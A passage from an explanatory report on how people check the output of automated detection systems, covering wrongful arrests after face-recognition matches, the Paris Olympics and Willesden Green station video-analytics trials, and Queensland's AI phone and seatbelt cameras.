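A better method is to have the examiner judge the faces before learning the software's answer, and then combine the two judgements statistically. Howard and colleagues credit a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues with showing that this improves accuracy. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, which draws on a test of 27 forensic departments in 14 countries, helps explain why. Trained examiners, people with a natural talent for faces and the best software were about equally accurate but differed on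 which faces were similar, and one can compensate for another when their mistakes differ.

But they are all looking at the same two pictures, and they may all be wrong if the innocent man looks like the culprit.

### Looking at the faces again and looking for other evidence

"Human review" of a face match can mean comparing the faces again or looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the match, such as phone records, payment records or a work schedule. Lawyers call such evidence corroboration.

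Corroboration is so valuable because the software returns people who look like the culprit, so even an innocent man on the list will resemble him. The search doesn't consider where the man was at the time of the crime, and if he is innocent, he was probably somewhere else.

In an invented example, the candidate chosen after a search is equally likely to be the culprit or an innocent lookalike. A second reviewer would accept 90% of culprits and 60% of lookalikes, so her agreement raises the chance that the candidate is the culprit only from 50% to 60%. Suppose a detective checks phone records instead, and these would place 80% of culprits at the scene but only 1% of lookalikes. If they place the candidate there, the chance that he is the culprit rises to about 99%. If they don't, it falls to about 17%. The phone records would be less useful if he lived next door to the scene, but adding reviewers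 can't substitute for such evidence if they all see the same resemblance.

Some evidence that seems to confirm a face match is not independent of it. A witness's description of the culprit's age, race and beard adds little, because the software has probably already selected a man of that age and race with a similar face. A criminal record adds little if the police searched a collection of mugshots, since everyone in it has been arrested before.

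Investigators can easily mistake a second comparison of the same faces for corroboration. In a letter about Kimberlee Williams, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) quotes a bank investigator's memo from 2020. An alert that used face recognition software had suggested Williams as the suspect in a bank fraud. The investigator wrote that comparing her arrest photos with stills from the bank "resulted in the identification of Williams." This was a second comparison of the faces, and the passage contains no other evidence.

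### The evidence police didn't collect about Robert Dillon

The case of Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, shows how much other evidence there can be. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man allegedly tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Most of what follows comes from the lawsuit Dillon filed in June 2026, which no court has yet decided.

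According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the officer who viewed the security footage photographed the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy. The photographs showed the suspect's face at an angle and partly in shadow. Another agency ran the photographs through a Florida police database, which returned Dillon, reportedly as a 93% match.

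Police had several ways to test the match without looking at his face again:

- The suspect was collecting food that he had ordered ahead, so McDonald's might have had his name and payment details. The lawsuit alleges that police never asked for them.
- The manager recognized him as a regular customer, which hardly fits a man who lived at the other end of the state.
- The investigating officer searched number plate records and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident.
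- A warrant for Dillon's phone location data could have shown where he was that night.

The police obtained one further piece of evidence. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that a restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup. A lineup normally tests a witness's memory by mixing the suspect with people who fit the same general description. But when a face search has supplied the suspect, he may look far more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup does. An honest witness with a good memory could well choose him, and the employee did, repeating the software's error.

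Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, eight months after the match. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident. Requesting his work records would probably have taken the police days. A man who approaches children is dangerous while he remains free, but arresting Dillon did nothing to stop the man responsible.

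A match can also seem stronger when it passes from one police force to another. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, got a warrant for Randal Reid over stolen handbags. The detective's affidavit credited the identification to "a credible source" and didn't mention face recognition. A detective in Baton Rouge then relied on that identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft. Both warrants rested on one search, although two police forces seemed to have identified Reid. He spent six days in jail in Georgia, although he had never been to Louisiana. The sheriff's office later settled his lawsuit for $200,000.

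### Osorio v. Kilmer

A judge can refuse a warrant for weak evidence only if the police describe that evidence honestly. This is a central issue in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal case in the Eastern District of Kentucky. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial, gives the details.

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence was fake and turned him away. Cameras recorded his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the footage through face recognition software, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that both showed the same man.

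In the criminal complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools", compared it with the video and seen that the men matched. But the pictures in the court file reportedly show two Black men with facial hair who otherwise look little alike, with different heads, haircuts, features and skin tones. If so, a careful second look might have caught the error. Such a check can work, particularly when the picture is good, but it depends on the reviewer being willing to reject the match.

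Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he remained in custody until 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because evidence from his employer showed that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and has claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith denied Kilmer immunity at this stage and let the suit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found good reason to think that Kilmer would not have got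 the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

Meredith was deciding only whether Osorio's allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Kilmer can still dispute the facts. Other federal courts don't have to follow the decision, and it leaves room for argument about what counts as corroboration. The Florence police already had a policy that a face match couldn't establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation. A detective who counts comparing the faces as further investigation could think he has followed the policy.

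### Jason Killinger's driving licence

Officers also have to be open to changing their minds when independent evidence contradicts a match. In September 2023, a live face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was standing in front of the officer and had several forms of identification in his pocket, including a Nevada driving licence that met federal identity standards and showed his photograph and a different name from the banned man's.

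According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the software had reported a match with 100% certainty, and the officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and confirm his identity with fingerprints. Jager had strong evidence against the match, but he treated it as evidence of a second crime because he suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state office that issues licences.

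Fingerprints would have been a good independent check, but the police arrested him to get them. They could have called the licensing office, or let him leave and investigated later, since the suspected offence was trespassing. Even if he had returned to a casino after sleeping there, he was no danger to anyone.

The casino's record of false matches should also have made Jager more doubtful. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the security director testified that about 10% of the system's matches were false. A former guard estimated from memory that the rate was closer to 50%, and said he saw up to a dozen false matches a day with scores of 100%.

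A detective, Monique Sheahan, later watched body camera footage of the banned man and saw that he and Killinger were different people. According to court records, her superiors ordered her not to write a report saying the arrest was wrongful. According to Killinger's complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that an arrest like this one required corroboration and that he had none. The casino has settled with Killinger. His lawyers have asked the judge to find the city liable without a trial, arguing that it failed to train its officers.

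### Detroit's rule on lineups

When Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, they had a rule against arresting people on a face match alone. She was eight months pregnant. Police had run a face search on petrol station footage and put her photograph in a lineup, where the victim of a carjacking picked her. As in Dillon's case, the lineup gave investigators a second piece of evidence that depended on the face match.

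In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Ed White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that Levy found the arrest troubling but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal. The ruling shows that evidence can satisfy a court even if it does little to test whether the match is right.

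In 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 to a man whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face search, and agreed to stricter rules for arrests. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face search or a photo lineup that came from one, and must also have evidence from another source.

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The settlement, the lawsuits and bad publicity probably all contributed to the fall. All of the 2025 searches were for Black males, and the three people known to have been wrongly arrested after Detroit's searches are also Black.

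Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. If searches in 2023 had produced leads at the same rate, detectives would have received about ten fewer leads a year after the drop from 100 searches to nine, although one lead is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate. Some of those leads might have solved serious crimes, and others might have pointed to innocent people, as happened with Woodruff. Detroit could learn more by recording whether independent evidence supported or contradicted each match.

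## Crowd and station cameras in Paris and London

During the 2024 Olympic Games, software scanning the Paris metro's cameras raised about 2,100 alerts, and the staff who checked them passed 14 to the security control room. The software looked for events, such as a person entering a tunnel or a bag left on a platform. It did not compare faces with photographs, and French law prohibited using it to identify anyone.

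The problem for reviewers of this kind of software is alerts that are correct but don't matter, rather than the arrest of a man because he resembles a thief. Transport for London (TfL) had the same problem when it tested similar software at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, in 2022 and 2023.

### What the French law allowed

French transport companies and towns were using such software before 2023, although the Sénat describes its legality at the time as uncertain. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 authorized a temporary experiment. It covered sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, along with the surrounding streets and the transport serving them. A decree limited the software to eight types of event:

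- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too many people in one place
- fires

The law banned facial recognition, other biometric techniques, and linking the software to other personal data. It also required people to keep control of the software at all times. An alert could only draw attention to one of the listed events and could not by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual. France's Constitutional Council cited this as one reason for upholding the article.

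The results come from *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025). The evaluation committee included members of parliament, independent experts and the organisations that used the software. Those organisations were the Paris police headquarters, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes. Between April and December 2024, they used it at about thirty events and on about 800 cameras. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used software from Wintics.

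### Error rates by type of event

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 893 | 26% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 67% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% |
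| Wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0% |

The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden zones. Many of its errors occurred because camera images are flat, so the head and chest of a passenger standing on the platform can appear to be over the track. Moving branches, animals and insects also set it off at Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue.

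Fire and fall detection worked very badly. Car headlights, emergency lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset triggered fire alerts. The Paris police dropped fall detection before the operational phase because the software could not distinguish people from objects of a similar size. In Cannes, it identified the pavement as a person on the ground.

Only Cannes tested gun detection. At the film festival in May 2024, the software raised alerts for outstretched arms and someone scratching his nose, and missed some of the police officers' guns. It did better at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower, but it still confused guns with pushchairs and bag straps.

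A low share of false alerts can also mean that the operator set the threshold very high. RATP set the software to report crowd movements only above a certain speed and received no such alerts during the Olympics. Several operators set a high threshold for crowd density to reduce the load on their staff. These settings may have been sensible, but they leave little evidence about whether the software can recognize a dangerous crowd.

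The operators rarely measured how often the software missed an event. SNCF checked its incident reports and found no event that the software should have caught. At Vaires, the software detected two police patrols in the forbidden zone. The police checked whether there had been others only after the Comité d'évaluation asked, and found none. The committee had wanted staff to stage intrusions, small fires and abandoned bags to see which ones the software detected.

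### Correct alerts that nobody needed

After checking 270 abandoned-object alerts from the Olympics, SNCF considered only 21 (8%) relevant. Another 168 were false, mostly because the software had flagged station furniture, puddles or reflections. The remaining 81 correctly identified unattended objects, but these turned out to be cleaning equipment.

Even the forbidden-zone alerts were seldom useful. RATP counted 1,222 of them as correct during the Olympics, but only 11 as relevant to operations. Some correct alerts are for maintenance workers who are allowed in the zone. RATP attributed the low number mainly to the many security teams and event staff already in the stations, who could deal with a problem without hearing from the control room.

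SNCF's 8% can't be compared with RATP's 1% for abandoned objects because the two operators defined "relevant" differently. SNCF applied the term to objects that could be dangerous, such as luggage, opaque bin bags and gas bottles, whereas RATP's 14 relevant alerts were the ones its reviewers passed on to the security control room.

Very few alerts led to an intervention that would not have happened anyway. The Paris police had one, at Vaires, although they said 55 alerts during the Paralympics led their command room to act. SNCF had seven, including those during its pre-Olympic tests. The state budgeted about €238,000 for SNCF's part in the experiment, or about €34,000 per intervention, excluding staff time. That is a lot to spend on catching trespassers, unless one of them was about to step in front of a train.

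### How control-room staff checked the alerts

RATP put its reviewers in a separate room. They looked at the picture, then at neighbouring cameras for a different angle, and worked in pairs if they were unsure. If they still thought something was wrong, they called the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone.

SNCF sent the alerts to its ordinary video operators, who could open any of 11,000 station cameras. Each alert gave the type of event, the camera and the time, but didn't mark the suspicious object or person on the picture. RATP would have liked a mark, but SNCF preferred its operators to analyse the picture without being influenced by the software. A mark would save time in a crowded station hall, but SNCF's concern is reasonable because labels swayed people's judgements in the experiments on faces.

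France's human rights commission, the CNCDH, warned in June 2024 that automation bias could leave staff carrying out the machine's suggestions instead of controlling it. RATP's figures show no sign of this, because its reviewers forwarded fewer than 1% of the alerts. But most of those alerts were easy to dismiss, so the figures are little evidence of how the reviewers would treat a convincing false alert.

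In Cannes, the danger was that the volume of alerts would exhaust the officers reviewing them. The software raised 37,194 alerts from 17 cameras during the 13-day festival, or about two a minute, day and night, and only one municipal police officer was on each shift. The officers handled 25,639 of the alerts, and none required anyone to go and check the scene. Under the invented costs used earlier, review is worthwhile only if at least 0.06% of alerts are real, which would have been about 15 of those the officers handled. By that measure, Cannes would have done better to switch off most of the detectors.

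For later events, the town raised the threshold and chose its cameras more carefully, and the officers found the work more manageable. Across all the Cannes events, officers went to the scene for only one alert, which was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

Checking an alert is also useless if nobody can act on it in time. SNCF didn't use the software at stations where staff would have needed several minutes to reach a person crossing the tracks. RATP, which had people nearby, halved the time between an alert and an intervention.

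### The trial at Willesden Green

TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes a trial from October 2022 to September 2023 that used the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old. The software looked for many more things than the French law allows, including wheelchairs, litter, smoking, fare evasion and people who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes.

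Transport for London's (TfL) software raised over 44,000 alerts and sent about 19,000 of them live to the station's supervisors, about 55 a day. TfL kept the others for analysis, nearly all of which concerned fare evasion. The totals include alerts from staged tests that TfL used to train and check the software. TfL reports no real weapons, so all six weapon alerts probably came from tests in which a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station.

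Supervisors could mark an alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing none, or invalid. They acknowledged over 60% of the alerts and marked only 1% as invalid. The 1% is not a reliable error rate, because using the system was voluntary and some supervisors answered hours or days late, so TfL had the software acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour. TfL writes that the software produced many false alerts for bikes and e-scooters because it couldn't distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter. The software raised 644 bike and e-scooter alerts before TfL switched them off. If a third of those were false, they alone would make up more than 1% of all the alerts supervisors received.

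Other alerts were accurate but still a nuisance. Alerts about newspapers and paper cups annoyed staff until TfL disabled the litter detector. The detector at one platform-end gate raised an alert every time a train terminated and its driver walked through, so TfL removed that gate from the trial.

TfL was more positive about detecting falls than the French committee. It says the software detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help, as well as rough sleepers and people sitting with their legs over the platform edge. TfL had trained the software on staff acting out falls at the same station, whereas the French law didn't allow operators to train software on their own footage. That could explain some of the difference, but TfL doesn't say how many falls the software detected correctly, reported falsely or missed.

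### Matching fare evaders by hand

The software recorded over 26,000 cases of suspected fare evasion in eleven months. TfL didn't send them to station staff, because trade unions feared that confronting people would lead to violence. Its revenue team had planned to check each case, but there were more than 300 on some days, so TfL set the software to acknowledge them automatically.

Fare evasion is common enough that people can find cases the software missed by watching recordings. TfL staff did this for several hours and used the missed cases to improve the detector, after which alerts rose sharply. They also found that the detector often wrongly counted a parent and child passing through the gate together as two people on one ticket. TfL fixed this by making the detector ignore anyone shorter than the gate, so it presumably also misses some children who haven't paid.

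In the second half of the trial, TfL tried to catch repeat offenders. It had begun by blurring every face, but now removed the blurring from fare-evasion images. The software still performed no facial recognition, so people had to do the matching:

1. A station assistant who saw a familiar fare evader filed a report.
2. A revenue inspector searched the alerts for one that fitted the report.
3. The inspector sent the pictures to the assistant, who confirmed or denied that they showed the same person.
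4. The inspector looked for the same face in other alerts and linked them.
5. If the person travelled at regular times, inspectors could wait at the station.

The third step is a good check because the assistant had seen the person and wasn't just comparing two photographs. The fourth is weaker because the inspector had to recognize a stranger across several pictures from old cameras. Station staff filed only a few reports, and TfL couldn't build a case against anyone.

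### What a reviewer has to find out

A single frame can show that a person is on the track. A reviewer still has to decide whether the person is a maintenance worker, but may be able to tell quickly from their clothes or the work schedule. Night supervisors at Willesden Green asked TfL to switch off all alerts outside opening hours except those for people on the track.

No single frame can show that a bag is abandoned, because that depends on where its owner is and whether he is coming back. The software can only apply a rule, for example that nobody has stood beside the bag for a minute. This can cause a false alarm when the owner is just outside the picture, hidden behind his luggage or wearing a coat the colour of the wall. The software can also miss an abandoned bag if a stranger stops next to it, because it can't tell one person from another and treats the bag as attended. According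 to the Comité d'évaluation, the software usually detected luggage correctly when the surrounding area was empty, which is unusual in a busy station.

The reviewer therefore has to replay the footage or search other cameras for the person who put the bag down. Software could do part of this. SNCF and RATP had joined a European project called Prevent, which tried to trace bag owners by the colour of their clothes and their general shape, without biometrics. Article 10 didn't allow that, so they cancelled their 2024 tests. The restriction protects passengers' privacy but leaves the reviewer with more work.

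At Willesden Green, the software raised 1,953 alerts for people who had sat on a bench too long. TfL based some of its time limits on past suicide attempts. The software could time how long someone sat, but staff had to judge whether the person was in danger, and they might have to talk to the person to find out. Staff acknowledged only 36% of the bench alerts and the alerts for crossing the yellow line at the platform edge, taken together. Some supervisors may have acted without acknowledging the alert, since TfL says that over 300 alerts led to an extra announcement asking passengers to stand back.

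Neither trial published how long a check took for each type of event, so an operator can count the bags its staff would have to check but cannot work out how many reviewers it needs.

### The case for continuing and the case against

SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. Their attention would flag even with fewer cameras, but software can at least show them where to look. The software was most useful to the French operators at night and in large areas with few staff, such as the uninhabited riverbank at Vaires, where police on bicycles could respond. The operators also got better at using it with practice. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software's operational value was limited but real, and that the experiment had not infringed civil liberties. It left politicians to decide whether to end or extend the experiment.

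The Olympics were a poor test of the software's usefulness because so many police and volunteers were present. But article 10 allowed the software only at high-risk events, which tend to have the most police. A quiet railway line on a winter night would be a better test but would require a much broader law.

Opponents fear that kind of expansion. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, said in 2022 that software which detects suspicious behaviour changes both the degree and the nature of surveillance in public places. It said the software could affect how people exercise their freedoms, and that only a specific law, passed after a democratic debate, could permit it. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023) asked members of parliament to ban it, arguing that nobody could show it was necessary or proportionate. The very small number of interventions is evidence for that view,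 but weaker evidence than it seems, because so many police were on duty.

Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank, called the French trial a "pseudo-experiment" before it started. That was too harsh, because the evaluation reported the failures openly. But the operators chose their own indicators and hardly measured missed detections, and three of the four tested the same company's software.

The fear that surveillance will expand also has some basis. An Assemblée nationale report supports letting shops use such software, with the safeguards from the Olympic law. TfL designed the Willesden Green system to blur all faces, but stopped blurring those of suspected fare evaders when it extended the trial. In *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, the technology site Techdirt criticizes the trial as one more layer of surveillance in a city that already has facial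 recognition. TfL nevertheless planned further trials in early 2025 after testing software that detects people on the tracks, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*.

The French experiment expired on 31 March 2025, but the bill for the 2030 winter Olympics revived it. An article in a separate security bill would have extended it. In *Amendement N°CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues called the software ineffective and proposed deleting that article, and the Assemblée nationale's law committee agreed. The full Assembly can still restore the article. During the committee's work on the Olympic bill, one speaker said that when the renewed experiment ends in 2028, Parliament will have to pass a new law or, if the technology hasn't proved useful, give it up. Another count of alerts would do little to show whether the software is useful, but the staged intrusions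 and abandoned bags that the evaluators asked for in 2024 would at least show what it misses.

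## Roadside phone and seatbelt cameras in Queensland

In 2024, roadside cameras in Queensland, Australia, led to about 114,000 fines for holding a phone at the wheel or not wearing a seatbelt. Each fine was issued only after three people had checked the picture.

These reviewers have an easier job than those in a school or a metro station, because nobody needs an immediate answer. The driver has already left by the time anyone looks at the picture, and the fine arrives by post. An extra day of checking does little harm, although someone who texts while driving to work every morning could get several fines before the first letter arrives. A driver who thinks the reviewers made a mistake can ask for a review or go to court.

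### From the camera to the fine

Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads runs the programme. A contractor supplies the cameras and the detector, and iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* names it as Acusensus. The consultancy IIS Partners described the process in the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022) and updated that description in the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024).

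1. Radar triggers a camera, which takes several pictures of every passing vehicle, showing the number plate and the front seats.
2. A detector inside the camera looks for a phone or a missing seatbelt. If it finds neither, the system deletes the pictures.
3. If it finds a possible offence, it crops the picture so that nobody can identify the vehicle. One of the contractor's staff looks at the crop, and the contractor deletes the pictures if he sees no offence.
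4. Two reviewers at the Queensland Revenue Office, a government agency, check what remains.
5. A mailing company posts the fine to the vehicle's registered owner, who can pay it, name another driver or dispute it.

The count at each stage comes from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Stage | Received | Passed on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
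| Detector | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Contractor's reviewer | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 94.9% |
| Government reviewers | 137,000 | 114,000 | 16.8% |

The first row counts assessments, not vehicles, and the detector can assess the same photograph more than once. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew.

Assuming each assessment takes ten seconds, checking everything by hand would take about 320 full-time workers. The contractor's part of the work would take about four.

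### Why one human check isn't enough

The contractor's reviewers reject about 19 of every 20 pictures the detector flags. The flagging threshold is therefore quite low, which the Audit Office says lets people check more of the detector's decisions while its accuracy improves. A low threshold is sensible when a check takes seconds and delays nothing urgent.

The contractor's staff seem much better at rejecting false alerts than the invented reviewer in the earlier examples, who passes 5% of them. If the government reviewers were right every time, the contractor's staff passed about 23,000 of the nearly 2.6 million pictures that didn't deserve a fine, or 0.9%. The invented reviewer would have passed about 129,000, more than the number of fines. Some of the 23,000 may not have been mistakes, because the government reviewers can look up seatbelt exemptions, while the contractor's staff see only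 a cropped picture.

Even so, one in six of the pictures that the contractor passed on did not lead to a fine. The penalty for a phone offence is more than A$1,200 and four demerit points, according to Smy in *Privacy concerns raised over unfair AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines*. If one wrongful fine is as bad as letting ten offenders off, then under the earlier cost rule the state should fine a driver only when the chance that he committed the offence is above 91%. After the contractor's check, that chance is about 83%, so the government's check is worth having.

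Fines from the cameras work by persuading drivers that they will probably be caught, and a few missed offences don't change that much. A fine that arrives by post can't prevent a crash on the day of the offence. Someone could still reasonably give missed offences more weight because of the danger involved. The Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* says that distraction contributes to almost 20% of serious injuries on the state's roads, and that using a phone quadruples the risk of a crash.

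### What the auditor found

The Audit Office examined how the transport department manages the system's risks, not whether individual fines were right. It found that the department compares the detector's results with human assessments every week, sets accuracy targets in the contract and meets the contractor every quarter. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), audit director Tony Guerrero said that the weekly audit results are also used to train the detector.

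The main criticism was that the department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment, a year after state policy began to require one. It therefore didn't know whether it had identified all the risks. The department promised to finish the assessment by the end of 2025.

Smy reports that the state may have issued fines unfairly, which goes further than the Audit Office's report. The Audit Office listed inaccurate image recognition, poor handling of photographs and inadequate human involvement as risks to consider, not as faults it had found. But it didn't publish the results of the weekly audits, so its report isn't evidence that the fines are accurate either.

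The auditor in another Australian state, Victoria, was harsher about a similar programme. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the auditor found poor records, inaccurate data and privacy breaches in the storage of images, and couldn't determine whether the cameras had made the roads safer.

### Pictures of people in their cars

Extra reviewers add little time here, but each one is another stranger who sees inside people's cars. IIS Partners reported in 2024 that some of the pictures reaching the government reviewers showed nudity, sexual activity, drug use, weapons and domestic violence. Someone inside the programme had already accessed and disclosed images without permission. The department then improved its logs of who opens which picture, but in 2024 managers still checked them only when something made them suspicious.

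Reviewers tagged sensitive pictures as a "matter of concern" so that colleagues could avoid them, but the tag also made these pictures easy to search for. The Revenue Office was keeping every picture it received, even when its reviewers found no offence. IIS Partners recommended deleting the pictures without an offence unless there was a specific reason to keep them.

The department has built a tool that can blur part of a picture, but the Revenue Office chose not to use it because people might doubt evidence that officials had altered. The state's privacy regulator thought this was the wrong choice, since the rest of the picture can still show an offence. The issue came up when a couple on the Gold Coast received a seatbelt fine with a photograph that showed the wife's underwear.

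### What reviewers can do with more time

Early on, Queensland reviewers who weren't sure about a picture asked colleagues by sharing it, with comments, in Microsoft Teams. The department later had to delete the pictures and comments.

A second review is more useful if the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's answer, because knowing it could sway her, as the labels did in the face-matching experiments. The 2024 privacy assessment describes a picture as first "accepted" and then "quality assured", which suggests the second government reviewer knows what the first decided. Hiding the first answer would take almost no effort, and a third person could settle disagreements.

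Managers can also recheck a random sample of decisions, including rejections. About one in 20 of the pictures that reach the contractor's staff shows an offence, and people tend to miss targets this rare. If the staff missed a fifth of the offences, a random sample of 5,000 rejected pictures would contain about 55 of them. One person could recheck all 5,000 pictures in about 14 hours, provided the contractor kept them long enough. IIS Partners recommended in 2022 that the department study the accuracy of its own quality reviewers over time, but the department had not done so by 2024.

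Test pictures with known answers would reveal mistakes that the detector and human reviewers share. The weekly audits can't do this because they compare the detector with people, so if both mistake an empty hand for a phone, the audit records no error. For the tests, the department could photograph volunteers holding a phone, a wallet or nothing at all. The contractor's staff see about 7,400 pictures a day. Mixing in fifty tests, with offences as common as in the real pictures, would not change what the reviewers expect to see, whereas staging guns in a school probably would change what reviewers there expect.

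The detector also learns from the reviewers' yes and no answers, so if reviewers regularly mistake a certain hand position for a phone call, the detector will learn to make the same mistake.

### Appeals as a form of review

An appeal can correct such an error because the driver may have evidence that isn't in the picture, such as phone records that show no call or a receipt from the dentist who gave him an ice pack. If an official then cancels the fine, the contractor can use the picture, correctly labeled, as a training example.

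Appeals still leave many errors undetected. The letter may arrive weeks after the drive, when few people remember what they had in their hand, and it goes to the owner, who may not have been driving. Some innocent people will pay to avoid the trouble of appealing. Appeals also can't reveal missed offences, because drivers who weren't fined have nothing to appeal.

The Audit Office doesn't say how many of the 114,000 fines the state withdrew. That number alone would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that the fines are accurate or that appealing is difficult. It would be more useful if the state also published the reason for each withdrawal.

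### Fines that got past the reviewers

The best-known error of this kind happened in the Netherlands. In November 2023, Tim Hanssen received a fine of €380, plus €9 in fees, for holding a phone while driving the month before, according to his account in the AI Incident Database. He says he was scratching his head.

According to the Dutch government, the MONOcam camera system finds the driver's side of the windscreen and checks it for hands, electronic devices and phone holders. Boing Boing's *Man fined for scratching his head* (2024) reports that Hanssen, who works with image-analysis software, called the result a false positive. A person had also checked the photograph and approved the fine. Jacaranda FM's *Motorist claims he was incorrectly fined by AI-traffic camera* says the picture looks like a phone call at first, and only a closer look shows that the hand is empty. The reviewer might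 well have caught the error with another half a minute. Hanssen contested the fine and suggested training the detector on more pictures of drivers with nothing in their hands.

In July 2025, another Dutch driver, Floortje, was fined about $500 after driving home from having a wisdom tooth removed. She told a local broadcaster she had been holding an ice pack to her face, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025). PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver* adds that, by her account, the photograph also shows her phone in its holder. A reviewer who noticed that phone had good reason to look again at the object in her hand, although she could have owned a second phone.

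Two cases in the news are weak evidence of how often drivers are wrongly fined. Cameras that detect phone use led to some 73,000 Dutch fines in 2025, according to Dutch News' *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (2026). If 99.9% of those fines were correct, 73 drivers would have been wrongly fined, and most of them would never have spoken to a reporter. The same error rate in Queensland would mean 114 wrongful fines a year.

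Some of Queensland's documented errors were in the penalties, not in the reading of pictures. In September 2023, the state announced that it had wrongly given double demerit points to almost 2,000 drivers caught by the cameras, and had wrongly suspended 626 of them from driving. Mulach, in *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong*, reports that the government blamed a human "input" error in the programme's design. All of these drivers had committed an offence, so a perfect reviewer would have approved every picture. To catch this sort of error, someone has to follow a sample of cases through to the penalty.

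An accurate picture can also omit an important fact. James Lister, who chaired the parliamentary briefing, described constituents with a medical reason not to wear a seatbelt. For decades, police officers who stopped them had accepted a doctor's letter from the glove box. These constituents were now fined because the letter wasn't visible in the camera's picture and the state now required a new form.

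### The offences that nobody sees

In 2024, the detector dismissed about 205.7 million assessments. The Queensland Government says the system deletes pictures in which it finds no possible offence, so no reviewer sees them. The privacy regulator had raised the possibility of false negatives before the 2022 assessment, but the Audit Office doesn't say whether the weekly audits include any discarded pictures, which someone would have to sample to find out how many offences the detector misses.

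Phone and seatbelt offences are common enough to find by checking a random sample of the assessments the detector dismissed, though random samples are nearly useless for finding a missed gun. Suppose the detector catches 80% of offences and the reviewers make no mistakes. It would then have dismissed about 28,500 offences in 2024, or one in every 7,200 dismissed assessments. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 14, and one person could check it in seven weeks at ten seconds per assessment. Finding 14 would put the detector's catch rate between about 70% and 88%, while finding none would suggest that it catches at least 95%.

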